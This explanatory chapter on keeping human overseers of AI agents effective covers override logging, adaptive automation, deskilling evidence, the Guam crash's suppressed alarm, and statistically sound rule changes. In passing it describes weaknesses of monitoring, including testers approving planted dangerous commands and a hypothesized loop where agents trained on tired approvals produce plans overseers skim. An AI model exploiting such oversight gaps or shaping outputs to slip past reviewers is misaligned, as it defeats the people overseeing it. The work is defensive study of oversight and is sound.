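Bail decisions provide some evidence of this pressure. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This fits the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a lenient decision goes wrong. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article about bail in Kentucky, likewise reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same, so the judges can't have been responding only to better information about risk.

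Public attention can strengthen the effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

Most recruiters and judges chose their overrides badly, so some pressure to follow the protocol may be useful to discourage people from overriding on a hunch. But this pressure only improves decisions if people who feel sure are more often right, and a judge who has just heard about a violent crime may feel very sure and still be wrong. Pressure also doesn't have to eliminate overrides. In Allegheny County, staff left about a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated after getting a supervisor's approval.

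An organisation can even out the burden of explaining decisions by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the overseer followed the protocol. Overseers then can't count on avoiding questions by agreeing with the software. This won't help overseers who don't notice a problem, and failing to notice may be why most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted commands.

### Testing whether overrides help

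An organisation can find out whether its overrides help if it records them properly. Each entry needs the score, the protocol's instruction, the overseer's decision, the fact that prompted the decision and how the overseer checked that fact. The overseer has to write the entry before anyone knows the outcome, because it is easy to invent a good reason afterwards. The log should also include overrides that someone proposed and a superior refused, as may have happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

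Next, the company needs comparison cases, and the bail study suggests a fair way to choose them. If overseers let 1,000 extra sessions run, the company could have let the same number run by raising its threshold, so it should compare the overseers' choices with the 1,000 lowest-scoring sessions above the threshold. It should compare sessions that overseers stopped against the protocol with those that scored just below the threshold.

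The company should examine overrides toward more caution separately from those toward less, because their outcomes are visible in different ways. If an overseer lets a risky session run, any harm can happen and someone may discover it. But stopping a session prevents the harm, so a good decision can look needless. VioGén has the same problem, because when an officer rightly raises a woman's risk level, the extra protection may be what keeps her safe.

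To find out whether a stopped session was harmful, a reviewer can read the full transcript and run the remaining commands in an isolated copy of the system. The reviewer should not know which sessions were overrides.

The table gives invented results for one year. As in the escalation example, it assumes that a harmful session costs $5,000 if it runs and that stopping a harmless one costs $100. The last column compares each choice with following the protocol.

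| Sessions | Number | Harmful | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers let run against the protocol | 1,000 | 20 | −$2,000 |
| Lowest scores above the threshold, if let run | 1,000 | 50 | −$155,000 |
| Overseers stopped against the protocol | 200 | 20 | +$82,000 |
| Highest scores below the threshold, if stopped | 200 | 2 | −$9,800 |

In both directions, the overseers chose better than a changed threshold would have, so they evidently have information that the monitor lacks. But the sessions they let run caused slightly more harm than was saved by avoiding needless stops. If the company looked only at the total for all overrides, a gain of $80,000, it might encourage both kinds.

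The logged reasons can show where the loss comes from. Suppose that in 600 of the 1,000 sessions the overseers let run, they had checked that a signed contract covered the transfer, and 3 of these sessions were harmful. These overrides gained $44,700. In the other 400, the overseers wrote that the session "looked routine", and 17 were harmful, for a loss of $46,700. The company should keep accepting a contract check as a reason to override the protocol, but stop accepting "looked routine".

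Sorting overrides by reason is also more practical than ranking overseers. Someone who overrides 40 times a year provides far too little data for a reliable rating, since even 600 cases were generally too few to rate a judge. The company can still make comparisons between overseers fairer by assigning cases at random, so that nobody gets all the difficult ones.

Where overrides are rare, as in VioGén, there may be too few to analyse. The company can then recreate the Allegheny fault by showing overseers wrong scores in a few test cases where mistakes do no harm. If overseers override wrong scores much more often than correct ones, they are using their own information. If they override both equally often, their overrides are mostly noise. If they almost never override either, the company can't count on them to notice when the software fails, even if the protocol lets them override it.

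## Shifting work between people and software as conditions change

An override changes one decision but not how work is divided between people and software. A company can also change that division. At the software company, people might read every flagged transfer on a quiet day and leave the lowest-scoring ones to software on a busy day.

Engineers first studied how to shift work between people and software for pilots and other machine operators. In adaptive automation, software moves tasks to or from the operator, while in adaptable automation the operator decides when to hand over a task or take it back. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* traces adaptive automation to the finding that people who mainly watch for failures quickly get worse at it. Researchers hoped that occasional small manual tasks would prevent this.

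Adaptive automation is pre-planned if the company wrote down the trigger beforehand, and automatic if it didn't. With adaptable automation, the operator decides when to make a change.

### What can trigger a handover

The simplest trigger for shifting work between people and software is an event. For example, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user to approve actions after three in a row are blocked. The software company could similarly have people read every session for a week after its agents get a new model. An event trigger is easy to write down and check, but it covers only events that someone thought of.

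Software can also respond to the operator's workload. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, tested heart rate as a trigger, and *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes one based on air traffic controllers' brain activity. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, a review, reports that controllers performed better with such systems. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* describes a less intrusive method, which predicted the workload of people managing simulated drones from recent events and the operators' actions. In an oversight queue, the number of waiting flags would be an even simpler measure.

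*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim of adaptive automation as keeping people's workload within a proper range, not as low as possible, because attention slips when there is too little to do.

Like a fixed quota, a workload trigger can hide a sudden rise in harmful sessions, because software takes the extra flags and the overseers see their usual amount of work. The company should alert someone whenever the trigger fires and have a person check a sample of the flags the software took. The trigger also needs separate limits for moving work to software and returning it to people, such as 120 and 60 waiting flags. With a single limit of 100, work would move back and forth whenever the queue was near that number.

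A performance trigger depends on how well the overseer is doing, which the company could measure with planted cases, but a few cases a day make a noisy measure. Suppose an overseer who normally catches 80% of planted cases gets two a day, and the software reacts when the overseer misses both. It would react by mistake about once in 25 working days. If the overseer's detection rate fell to 50%, it would react about once in four days.

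Finally, operators can ask for the change themselves. They may know that they are tired, or that today's cases are unusual, before any measurement shows it. But deciding what to hand over adds work at the busiest moment, and someone whose attention has slipped may not notice. Johnson (2025) reports that experiments found meaningful differences between adaptive control, where the software decides, and adaptable control, where the person does. A company could also have software propose a handover and let the overseer accept or refuse it.

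### What the experiments found

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had participants keep a simulated aircraft on track and manage its fuel over three 30-minute sessions, while software monitored the engine gauges. Participants also had to notice when the software failed.

In one group, every participant took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only participants who had been monitoring poorly did so. The software then resumed the task. Both methods helped participants detect failures better afterward.

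The ten minutes may have reminded people what a failure looks like, or they may have broken the monotony. If monotony is the problem for overseers, almost any change of task would help, but if they need practice, they have to do the work that the software normally does.

*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) examines together how much of a task the software does and how control should shift over time. According to Johnson, intermediate levels of automation and shifting control both improved performance and supported situation awareness (knowing what is going on), compared with fully manual or fully automatic control. Operators also had better situation awareness when software helped with decisions than when it took over monitoring or carried out actions.

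That last result doesn't transfer easily to AI oversight, where a recommended decision can lead to automation bias. It is still a reason to let overseers look at some raw sessions themselves, even if software helps them reach a verdict.

In a military simulation, operators noticed more changes on the display and had a lower workload when help arrived only after their accuracy had dropped below a threshold than when help was constant.

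The direction of the shift also matters. In the driving experiment *Adaptive automation*, one version of the software took over the steering when drivers were visually distracted. Another steered until the driver was distracted, then forced the driver to take over. Drivers reported the lowest workload with the first version. But the automated steering never failed, so the experiment couldn't test whether drivers would have caught a mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues instead moved work from software to people, aiming to keep them able to catch mistakes.

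People who work with more automation can be slower to respond when it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants had to resolve conflicts that the software had missed. Those who had worked with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer than those who had worked with less. The group with more automation reported a slightly lower workload, though that difference could be due to chance. The group with less automation raised more false alarms, so they may have been faster partly because they were more inclined to see a conflict.

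Most of these experiments used short laboratory tasks, often with students. The flight simulation lasted 90 minutes and had clear right answers. An overseer of AI agents may do the job for years, and may spend ten minutes on one transcript and still be unsure whether it is harmful. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes research on AI oversight because much of it tests people on artificial checking tasks.

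The experiments support the idea that people monitor better if they sometimes do the task themselves, but they can't show how much manual work an overseer needs or how long the benefit lasts. A company could find out by giving some overseers an afternoon of manual work each week and comparing how many planted cases they and their colleagues catch over the following days.

### Learning to defer

In machine learning, a related method called learning to defer assigns work case by case. A model estimates whether it or a person is more likely to judge a case correctly, then either decides the case or passes it to the person.

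Let m be the probability that the software is right about a case, and h the probability that the person is. If only accuracy matters, the case goes to the person when

h > m.

A person's time also costs something. Let c be the cost of a review and L the cost of a wrong verdict. The expected cost is (1 − h) × L + c if the person decides and (1 − m) × L if the software does. The person should therefore get the case when

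h − m > c / L.

If a review costs $10 and an error costs $200, the person has to be more than 5 percentage points more accurate. (If missing a harmful session costs more than stopping a harmless one, the rule has to count the two errors separately, as in the escalation example.)

The software learns h from past cases where the company knows both the person's verdict and the right answer. Suppose there are 500 flagged data transfers and 500 flagged code changes a month.

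| | Software right | People right | Who gets the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfers | 90% | 85% | Software |
| Code changes | 80% | 92% | People |

Together, people and the software judge 450 transfers and 460 code changes correctly, or 910 in all. The software alone would get 850 right, and people alone 885. If a review cost $30 instead of $10, people would have to be more than 15 percentage points more accurate than the software to justify it, and the software would handle every case.

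Now suppose people's accuracy on code changes falls from 92% to 75% after the software is trained. The software still sends them these cases because it estimates their accuracy from their old verdicts. The total drops to 825, which is worse than if the software had decided every case.

People's accuracy could fall because experienced staff leave or the agents start writing more complicated code. The routing could also lower it, since the old verdicts came from people who saw a mixture of cases, and they now get one code change after another. A model that treats h as a fixed property of the person leaves out the effect of the work it sends them.

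For data transfers, the problem is that people no longer judge them, so the company stops learning how accurate people would be. If drift reduces the software's accuracy on transfers to 70%, the cases should go back to people, provided that people are still right 85% of the time, which they may not be after a year without practice.

The company can still send a random 5% of transfers, or 25 a month, to people. At the original accuracies, this would cause about one extra error a month. After six months, the company would have 150 verdicts, enough to estimate people's accuracy with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Someone else has to establish the right answer in these cases, or the company will only learn how often people agree with the software.

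### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate most of a job and leave people the parts they can't automate. Operators then mostly watch the system and step in only when something goes wrong, so they get little practice at the work they may suddenly have to do. Because those interventions are crucial, operators need more training than before, even though automation seems to make the job easier.

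An experienced workforce can hide this problem for years. This may have happened in Allegheny County, where the staff who noticed faulty risk scores had learned the job without the scores.

The argument depends on how quickly skills fade, whether they return, and how much practice people still get. Someone who works with software that points things out may keep more skill than someone who sees only the cases the software can't handle.

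### Endoscopists before and after AI

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The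 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

Critics pointed to other changes at the centres. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies, counting those with and without AI, had nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The increase came mainly from Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, so the patients may have differed too. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear drop, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing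 the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. In trials, such software usually increases detection. A busier schedule, a different mix of patients, or doctors searching less carefully in general would explain why detection was lower than before both with and without the software. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.

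The researchers argued in an interview with GI & Hepatology News that a drop at several centres and among most of the doctors points to a real change in behaviour. That pattern makes a fluke at one centre less likely, but it doesn't rule out causes that affected all four centres, such as the suspended screening programme.

Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had merely changed their habits. A skill the doctor doesn't use is no help to the patient, but the remedy would be different, since a bad habit might need only a reminder while a lost skill needs training.

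### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

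| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, however, the results are also consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors took part for about two years on average and would normally have improved over that time, so their unchanged results could hide some loss of skill.

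The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may therefore be temporary. That would not help an AI company much, because its overseers use their monitor every day and have to work without it on the day it fails.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancers in more than twice the share of patients without the software as with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. A monitor that flags many minor rule violations could similarly distract overseers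 from serious ones.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. There is even less evidence on newcomers. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with the software later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* identifies how trainees later perform without AI as the priority question for research.

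Bainbridge's argument remains plausible, but the colonoscopy evidence supports it only weakly. Colonoscopy is also a mild test of the argument, because a doctor who uses the software still moves the camera and looks at the whole bowel, whereas an overseer never opens most of the sessions that a monitor clears. If practice preserves skill, overseers are at greater risk of losing it.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

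Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing wears down the attention, judgement and expertise it requires.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval. A tired overseer may approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, and training on those approvals would produce more such plans, which later overseers would examine even less. This could happen without anyone intending it. They present the loop as a risk and don't demonstrate it in a real system.

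Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays, or developers who describe how tedious it is to supervise a coding agent. This evidence makes a decline among overseers plausible but doesn't measure it. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only judges results, whereas an overseer has to follow a plan while an agent carries it out. That explains why overseeing is harder, but people also get better at hard tasks, and only measurements over months or years could show how much overseers improve.

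The paper is a position paper and tests none of its proposals. Some have evidence from elsewhere.

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overseers record their own view before seeing the AI's | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions found that similar measures can reduce overreliance, though users may dislike them |
| Overseers regularly do the task without AI | Manual work helped in the flight simulation, but that was not a test with AI agents |
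| The company plants errors and responds to misses with a break or retraining | Planted errors can measure attention, as in Anthropic's study of testers, but that study did not test the response |
| Software checks whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Software checks whether an agent's style changes as overseers tire | New proposal, untested |
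| Nobody oversees work from which they benefit | The bank cases show the conflict of interest, but they are not a test of the remedy |

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. An overseer who has stopped reading would produce this pattern, but so would one who has become quicker with experience. Planted errors can distinguish the two. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to rate staff. Overseers who know their reviews are timed can also leave a transcript open while they do something else.

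The software company could combine manual practice with its audit sample. Once a week, each overseer might read 20 unflagged sessions without a score or a summary, which would take about half a day. In the original triage example, only about one unflagged session in 4,900 was harmful, so the overseer would almost never find a real case. The company would have to add a few planted harmful sessions. The real sessions would still count towards the audit.

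### Eight tutors and an AI teaching assistant

Overseers also have to care enough about the work to do it well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked workshop participants to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Many checked every answer and found this frustrating. The researchers concluded that oversight work should be stimulating, have a tolerable workload, and give people a sense of mastery, some autonomy and connection with others.

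*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each week, every tutor had to review at least five of its conversations and comment on its behaviour.

The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but the task was repetitive and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". For most of the course the comments did not affect the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first.

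After two months, the researchers changed the interface in six ways.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Valued highly, made the work more stimulating |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Valued highly, created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Valued, but tutors wanted them more often |
| One revision of the AI assistant based on tutors' feedback | Gave the work more meaning, but tutors wanted continuous changes |
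| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Messages to students | Allowed more targeted help, but did little to connect tutors with students |

Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. However, all but one rated the work as equally or less connected to other people than before, even though they praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page may have made the tutors notice the connection that was missing.

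The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers measured how the tutors experienced the work, not whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. Overseers could even catch fewer mistakes if they use the filter to avoid long or dull conversations and miss the problems there. A company that offers such a filter should still assign some cases at random.

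The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements but can't settle them, so the teaching team or whoever deploys the assistant has to decide how it should behave. Until someone does, the company can't tell whether an overseer's accuracy has fallen, because it has no agreed answers to check the overseer's verdicts against.

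## Changing the rules under a written plan

Even when people agree on the rules of an oversight protocol, somebody has to change them as the cases change. Letting anyone change them is risky, even when the aim is only to reduce false alarms.

### The warning that no longer covered Guam's runway

In the early hours of 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three nautical miles short of Guam's airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300* by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran approach control on the island.

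Its controllers had software meant to alert them when an aircraft sank, or was about to sink, below a safe altitude. When the FAA installed it in 1990, it covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Controllers thought many of the alerts were false, so FAA technicians prepared a version that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles. It went into operation in February 1995. The software then covered only a ring one nautical mile wide, which was under 4% of the original area and far from the runway.

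The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduce the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash. The Board mainly blamed the crew, because the captain descended too early and his two colleagues failed to monitor and challenge him properly. The Board also named the suppressed warning as a contributing factor. With the original settings, an alert would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact, which the Board judged long enough for the controllers to warn the crew and the crew to avoid the hill.

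It is a little less certain that the controller would have reacted. He had stopped monitoring the flight, and he did not respond to a visual alert from a different system six seconds before the crash. But the suppressed system would also have sounded an alarm, which is harder to overlook.

The false alarms were also a problem. Within 17 days of the crash, the FAA had adjusted the software and restored full coverage, and controllers then got about 18 false alarms a day. At that rate, they would have heard roughly 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash, and people who hear that many may stop reacting. Reducing the number was reasonable, but it was a mistake to do so by silencing them across almost the whole area and to leave it that way for two and a half years.

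### What would have exposed the change

The FAA meant the change to be temporary, but it could not explain the reasons for it when investigators asked. A record of those reasons, and of what had to happen before the alerts came back, would have helped whoever looked at the system next.

A useful record also names a person who must act on it by a certain date. FAA inspectors recorded the suppression in July 1995, but they listed it as "informational" because the agency had no established policy on the warnings. That meant nobody had to act on it, and the next inspection report, in April 1997, didn't mention it.

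A simple test would have revealed the problem on any day after February 1995. Someone could have simulated an aircraft descending too low towards the runway and waited for the alert, as investigators did after the crash. Checking that the software was running would not have been enough, because it was running and monitoring the outer ring.

An expiry date would have required someone to decide whether to keep the suppression. With a 90-day limit, the alerts would have returned in May 1995 unless the controllers had asked for an extension and been granted one. Instead, the FAA carried the suppression over when it installed new software in April 1996. TD Bank similarly left a rule off for a decade after switching it off "temporarily".

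Expiry dates suit changes that weaken a protection, because the protection returns unless someone renews the change. An expiry date on the protection itself would let it lapse by default, which is why the Robodebt Commission didn't want the markers for vulnerable welfare recipients to expire automatically.

### How clinical trials plan their changes

Adaptive trials in medicine are a compromise between fixed rules and free changes. As in other randomised trials, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison group. They may also change the trial while it is running, for instance by stopping early or dropping a dose, but only in ways they specified before seeing the results.

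The reason for specifying changes beforehand is statistical. Suppose a treatment does nothing. Researchers who test the data once, at the 5% level, have a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't real. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as one test succeeds, the risk rises to about 14%. (Five tests on separate data would make it 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The increase is smaller here because each test includes the patients from the earlier ones.)

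Researchers can bring the risk back to 5% by making each test stricter. The table shows two standard ways to do this, named after the statisticians who proposed them. Each entry is the level a result must reach before the researchers may stop and declare a difference.

| Look at the data | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
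| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Overall risk of a false positive | 14% | 5% | 5% |

O'Brien and Fleming's version makes it very hard to stop early, when there are few patients and a lucky run can look impressive. In return, the last test is almost as easy to pass as if nobody had looked at the data earlier.

In many large trials, an independent monitoring committee sees the interim results but the people running the trial do not. These committees usually treat the calculated boundaries as guidance. A boundary normally concerns a single outcome, so if a drug crosses it for heart attacks but seems to cause strokes, the committee has to weigh one against the other. It may also know that some of the data are unreliable, or that another trial has just found the opposite.

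The committee can continue a trial after the results have crossed the boundary for benefit without raising the risk of a false positive, although patients in the comparison group may go without a better treatment for longer. But if it stops the trial and declares a benefit before the results reach the boundary, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

### Where oversight resembles a trial

Engineers who keep adjusting a monitor until its test results look good have the same problem as researchers who keep testing until they find a difference. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful sessions, and an engineer tries 20 new versions of its instructions on the same 100 test cases. None of them is better than the original. Each score varies by about 4 percentage points through chance, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically be around 87%. The engineer installs that version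 expecting an improvement, but it will still catch only about 80% of harmful sessions.

The company can fix this by testing the chosen version again on cases that nobody used to choose it. It also needs to record how many versions the engineer tried, because an 87% result is much stronger evidence if it came from the first attempt.

Even a planned change may not account for the effect of repeated looks. The pre-planned adaptation described at the beginning raised the threshold for outside transfers from 0.7 to 0.75 if overseers dismissed more than 95 of 100 flags. Suppose 8% of these flags are for harmful sessions, and overseers judge every flag correctly. They will dismiss 92 of 100 on average, but more than 95 in about 9% of batches by chance. After five batches, the probability that the threshold has risen by chance is about 38%. Requiring more than 950 dismissals out of 1,000 would nearly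 eliminate the problem, but the protocol would respond more slowly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A trial assigns patients at random, so its groups differ only by chance and by treatment. A company that changes a threshold on 1 March and compares February with March cannot be sure that the threshold caused any difference, because its agents may have got a new model in the same week. It could instead assign sessions at random to the old rule or the new one for a while, if both are safe enough to use.

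Unlike a trial, oversight also has no planned last look at the data, so boundaries calculated for five looks don't cover the sixtieth. If a company keeps testing a growing set of data at the 5% level, it will eventually find a statistically significant change even if nothing has changed.

People can also adapt to the rules, whereas a disease doesn't respond to a trial's stopping boundary. An employee who learns that the monitor flags transfers of more than 1,000 records can make two transfers of 900. Good results from before a change are therefore weak evidence of how well the new rule will work once people know about it.

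A false positive in a drug trial is also more serious, because it can put a useless drug on the market. A false alarm about drift wastes only a few hours of investigation, so the company can reasonably accept more than a 5% risk of one while demanding stronger evidence before it weakens a rule.

### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. This is a burden for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it often. Under a law passed in December 2022, the agency can authorise a set of future changes when it authorises the device. The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

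In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA divides such a plan into three parts: the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. For a hypothetical program that marks possible bleeding on brain scans, the description might say that the manufacturer will retrain the program on images from a new make of scanner. The protocol would set out how to retrain and test it, including the results it must achieve, such as finding at least 92% of bleeds. The impact assessment would cover the benefits of the change and its risks, such as the program getting worse on images from the old scanners, and how the tests would detect this.

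The test scans have to be independent of those used to build the program, and should generally come from different hospitals. This deals with the engineer's problem of choosing the luckiest of 20 versions, as long as the manufacturer doesn't keep reusing the same test scans.

The manufacturer can release the retrained program without asking again if it finds 93% of bleeds and meets the other criteria, but the plan doesn't cover the release if it finds only 90%. Using the program for a purpose the plan doesn't mention would probably require a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face a court order or seizure of the device. Skipping a planned change doesn't count as a departure, so manufacturers, like monitoring committees, have more freedom to hold back than to go ahead.

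The plan can cover changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically. Either way, the FDA wants manufacturers to tell users in the labelling that the device has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version authorised before any changes under that plan. A fixed point of comparison is useful for oversight too, because small losses can add up without one. If each update of a monitor may be one percentage point worse than the previous version, ten acceptable updates can leave the monitor ten points worse than the original.

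A plan covers only the changes people anticipated, and nobody at the software company had anticipated contractors. An unforeseen change still needs a full review, which takes time. The company also has no outside agency to approve its plan, so it has to find someone inside who can reject it.

### A procedure for an oversight protocol

The table shows what a plan could look like for the company's rule on outside transfers. The numbers are only examples.

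| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| What may change | The threshold, between 0.65 and 0.75 |
| What prompts a review | 17 or more of 100 planted cases missed in a month, three misses in a month of audits, or a new model for the agents |
| Test before the change | 30 days beside the old rule, then fresh planted cases |
| Who may tighten | Any overseer on duty, with a review within a week |
| Who may loosen | The head of data security, who doesn't control the review budget |
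| Expiry | Loosened rules lapse after 90 days |
| Way back | The old rule stays installed, and the company keeps enough reviewers to run it |

The number of flags is a poor signal of drift, as the triage example showed. Planted cases are better because the company knows the right answer. If the company plants 100 cases a month, a monitor that normally catches 90% of them will miss 17 or more in only about 2% of months, or about once every four years. If its detection rate falls to 80%, it will miss that many in about 81% of months.

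Planted cases only represent harm that somebody has already imagined, so the plan also uses audit samples. With 100 audits a day, three misses in 30 days would occur in about 2% of months if the monitor were working as before, and in about 59% of months if its detection rate fell to 50%.

Some signals don't depend on verdicts. For example, the company can count sessions in which an agent uses a tool or contacts a server that doesn't appear in last month's records. This count would have jumped when the first contractor arrived. A jump shows that the rule is being used on cases its authors hadn't seen, but the rule may still be right.

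During the trial run, the company applies both rules to every session but acts only on the old rule's result. It then looks at the sessions where the two results differ.

For a looser rule, this takes almost no extra work, because people already review the sessions it would stop flagging. Suppose 900 transfers a month score between 0.70 and 0.75, and reviewers find that 9 are harmful. At $10 a review, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 would save $9,000 a month. If each harmful session that runs does $5,000 of damage, the change would also cause $45,000 of harm a month. The company should leave the threshold alone, even though reviewers dismiss 99% of these flags.

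A stricter rule takes more work to test than a looser one, since someone has to read sessions that the old rule didn't flag. But it is easier to evaluate once it's in force, because the company keeps getting verdicts on the extra sessions and soon sees whether the change was worthwhile. If the company loosens a rule, it stops getting verdicts on the sessions that are no longer flagged and loses the evidence that would show the change was a mistake. It should therefore keep sending a random share of those sessions to people, so that whoever decides on an extension after 90 days has evidence to use.

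**Authority to tighten and to loosen.** This difference in evidence is one reason to make loosening harder than tightening. The other is the pressure to save money, which led managers at US Bank and TD Bank to loosen their monitoring. But requiring a second person's approval doesn't give much protection if both people want the same thing. At Guam, for example, the local facility proposed the suppression and the FAA's regional office approved it.

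Easy tightening can also cause problems. An overseer who lowers a threshold after a bad day may fill the queue with flags that nobody has time to read. The review within a week is meant to catch this. Making rules easier to tighten than to loosen also makes less sense where a false positive does serious harm. OpenAI's revised criteria for telling the police about users are stricter in one sense, but a mistaken referral can send armed officers to an innocent person's door. In such cases, both tightening and loosening need evidence and a second opinion.

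Each entry in the log of changes gives the old and new values, the reason, the person who approved the change, the evidence, and the expiry date. It also lists the versions the company tried and rejected, and the cases it used to choose among them. The people who handle the cases should be able to read the log, since they are the most likely to notice that a reason no longer applies.

A company can restore an old threshold setting in minutes, but if it dismissed half its reviewers after loosening the rule, it can't simply return to the old way of working. As with any new escalation rule, someone also has to apply the restored rule to the sessions that passed while the looser one was in force.

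### When software changes the rules by itself

Automatic adaptation can respond within hours, which is valuable if agents suddenly start failing in a new way. But the software usually learns from reviewers' verdicts, so if people approve out of habit, those approvals still count as evidence. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands. A program that learned from their answers would have learned to classify such commands as mostly fine.

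The error can then reinforce itself. Suppose the company's software adjusts the threshold so that reviewers confirm at least 7% of flags as harmful. At first the queue has 218 flags a day, 18 of them for harmful sessions. Reviewers recognise 16 of those, just over 7% of all flags, so the threshold stays where it is.

Then the reviewers get tired and recognise only 9 harmful sessions, or about 4% of the flags. The software raises the threshold until the queue has 79 flags. Of these, 12 are for harmful sessions, and the reviewers recognise 6. The confirmed share is back above 7%, which looks healthy, but the company now discovers 6 harmful sessions a day instead of 16. Because the reviewers see less harm, they also have even less reason to look carefully.

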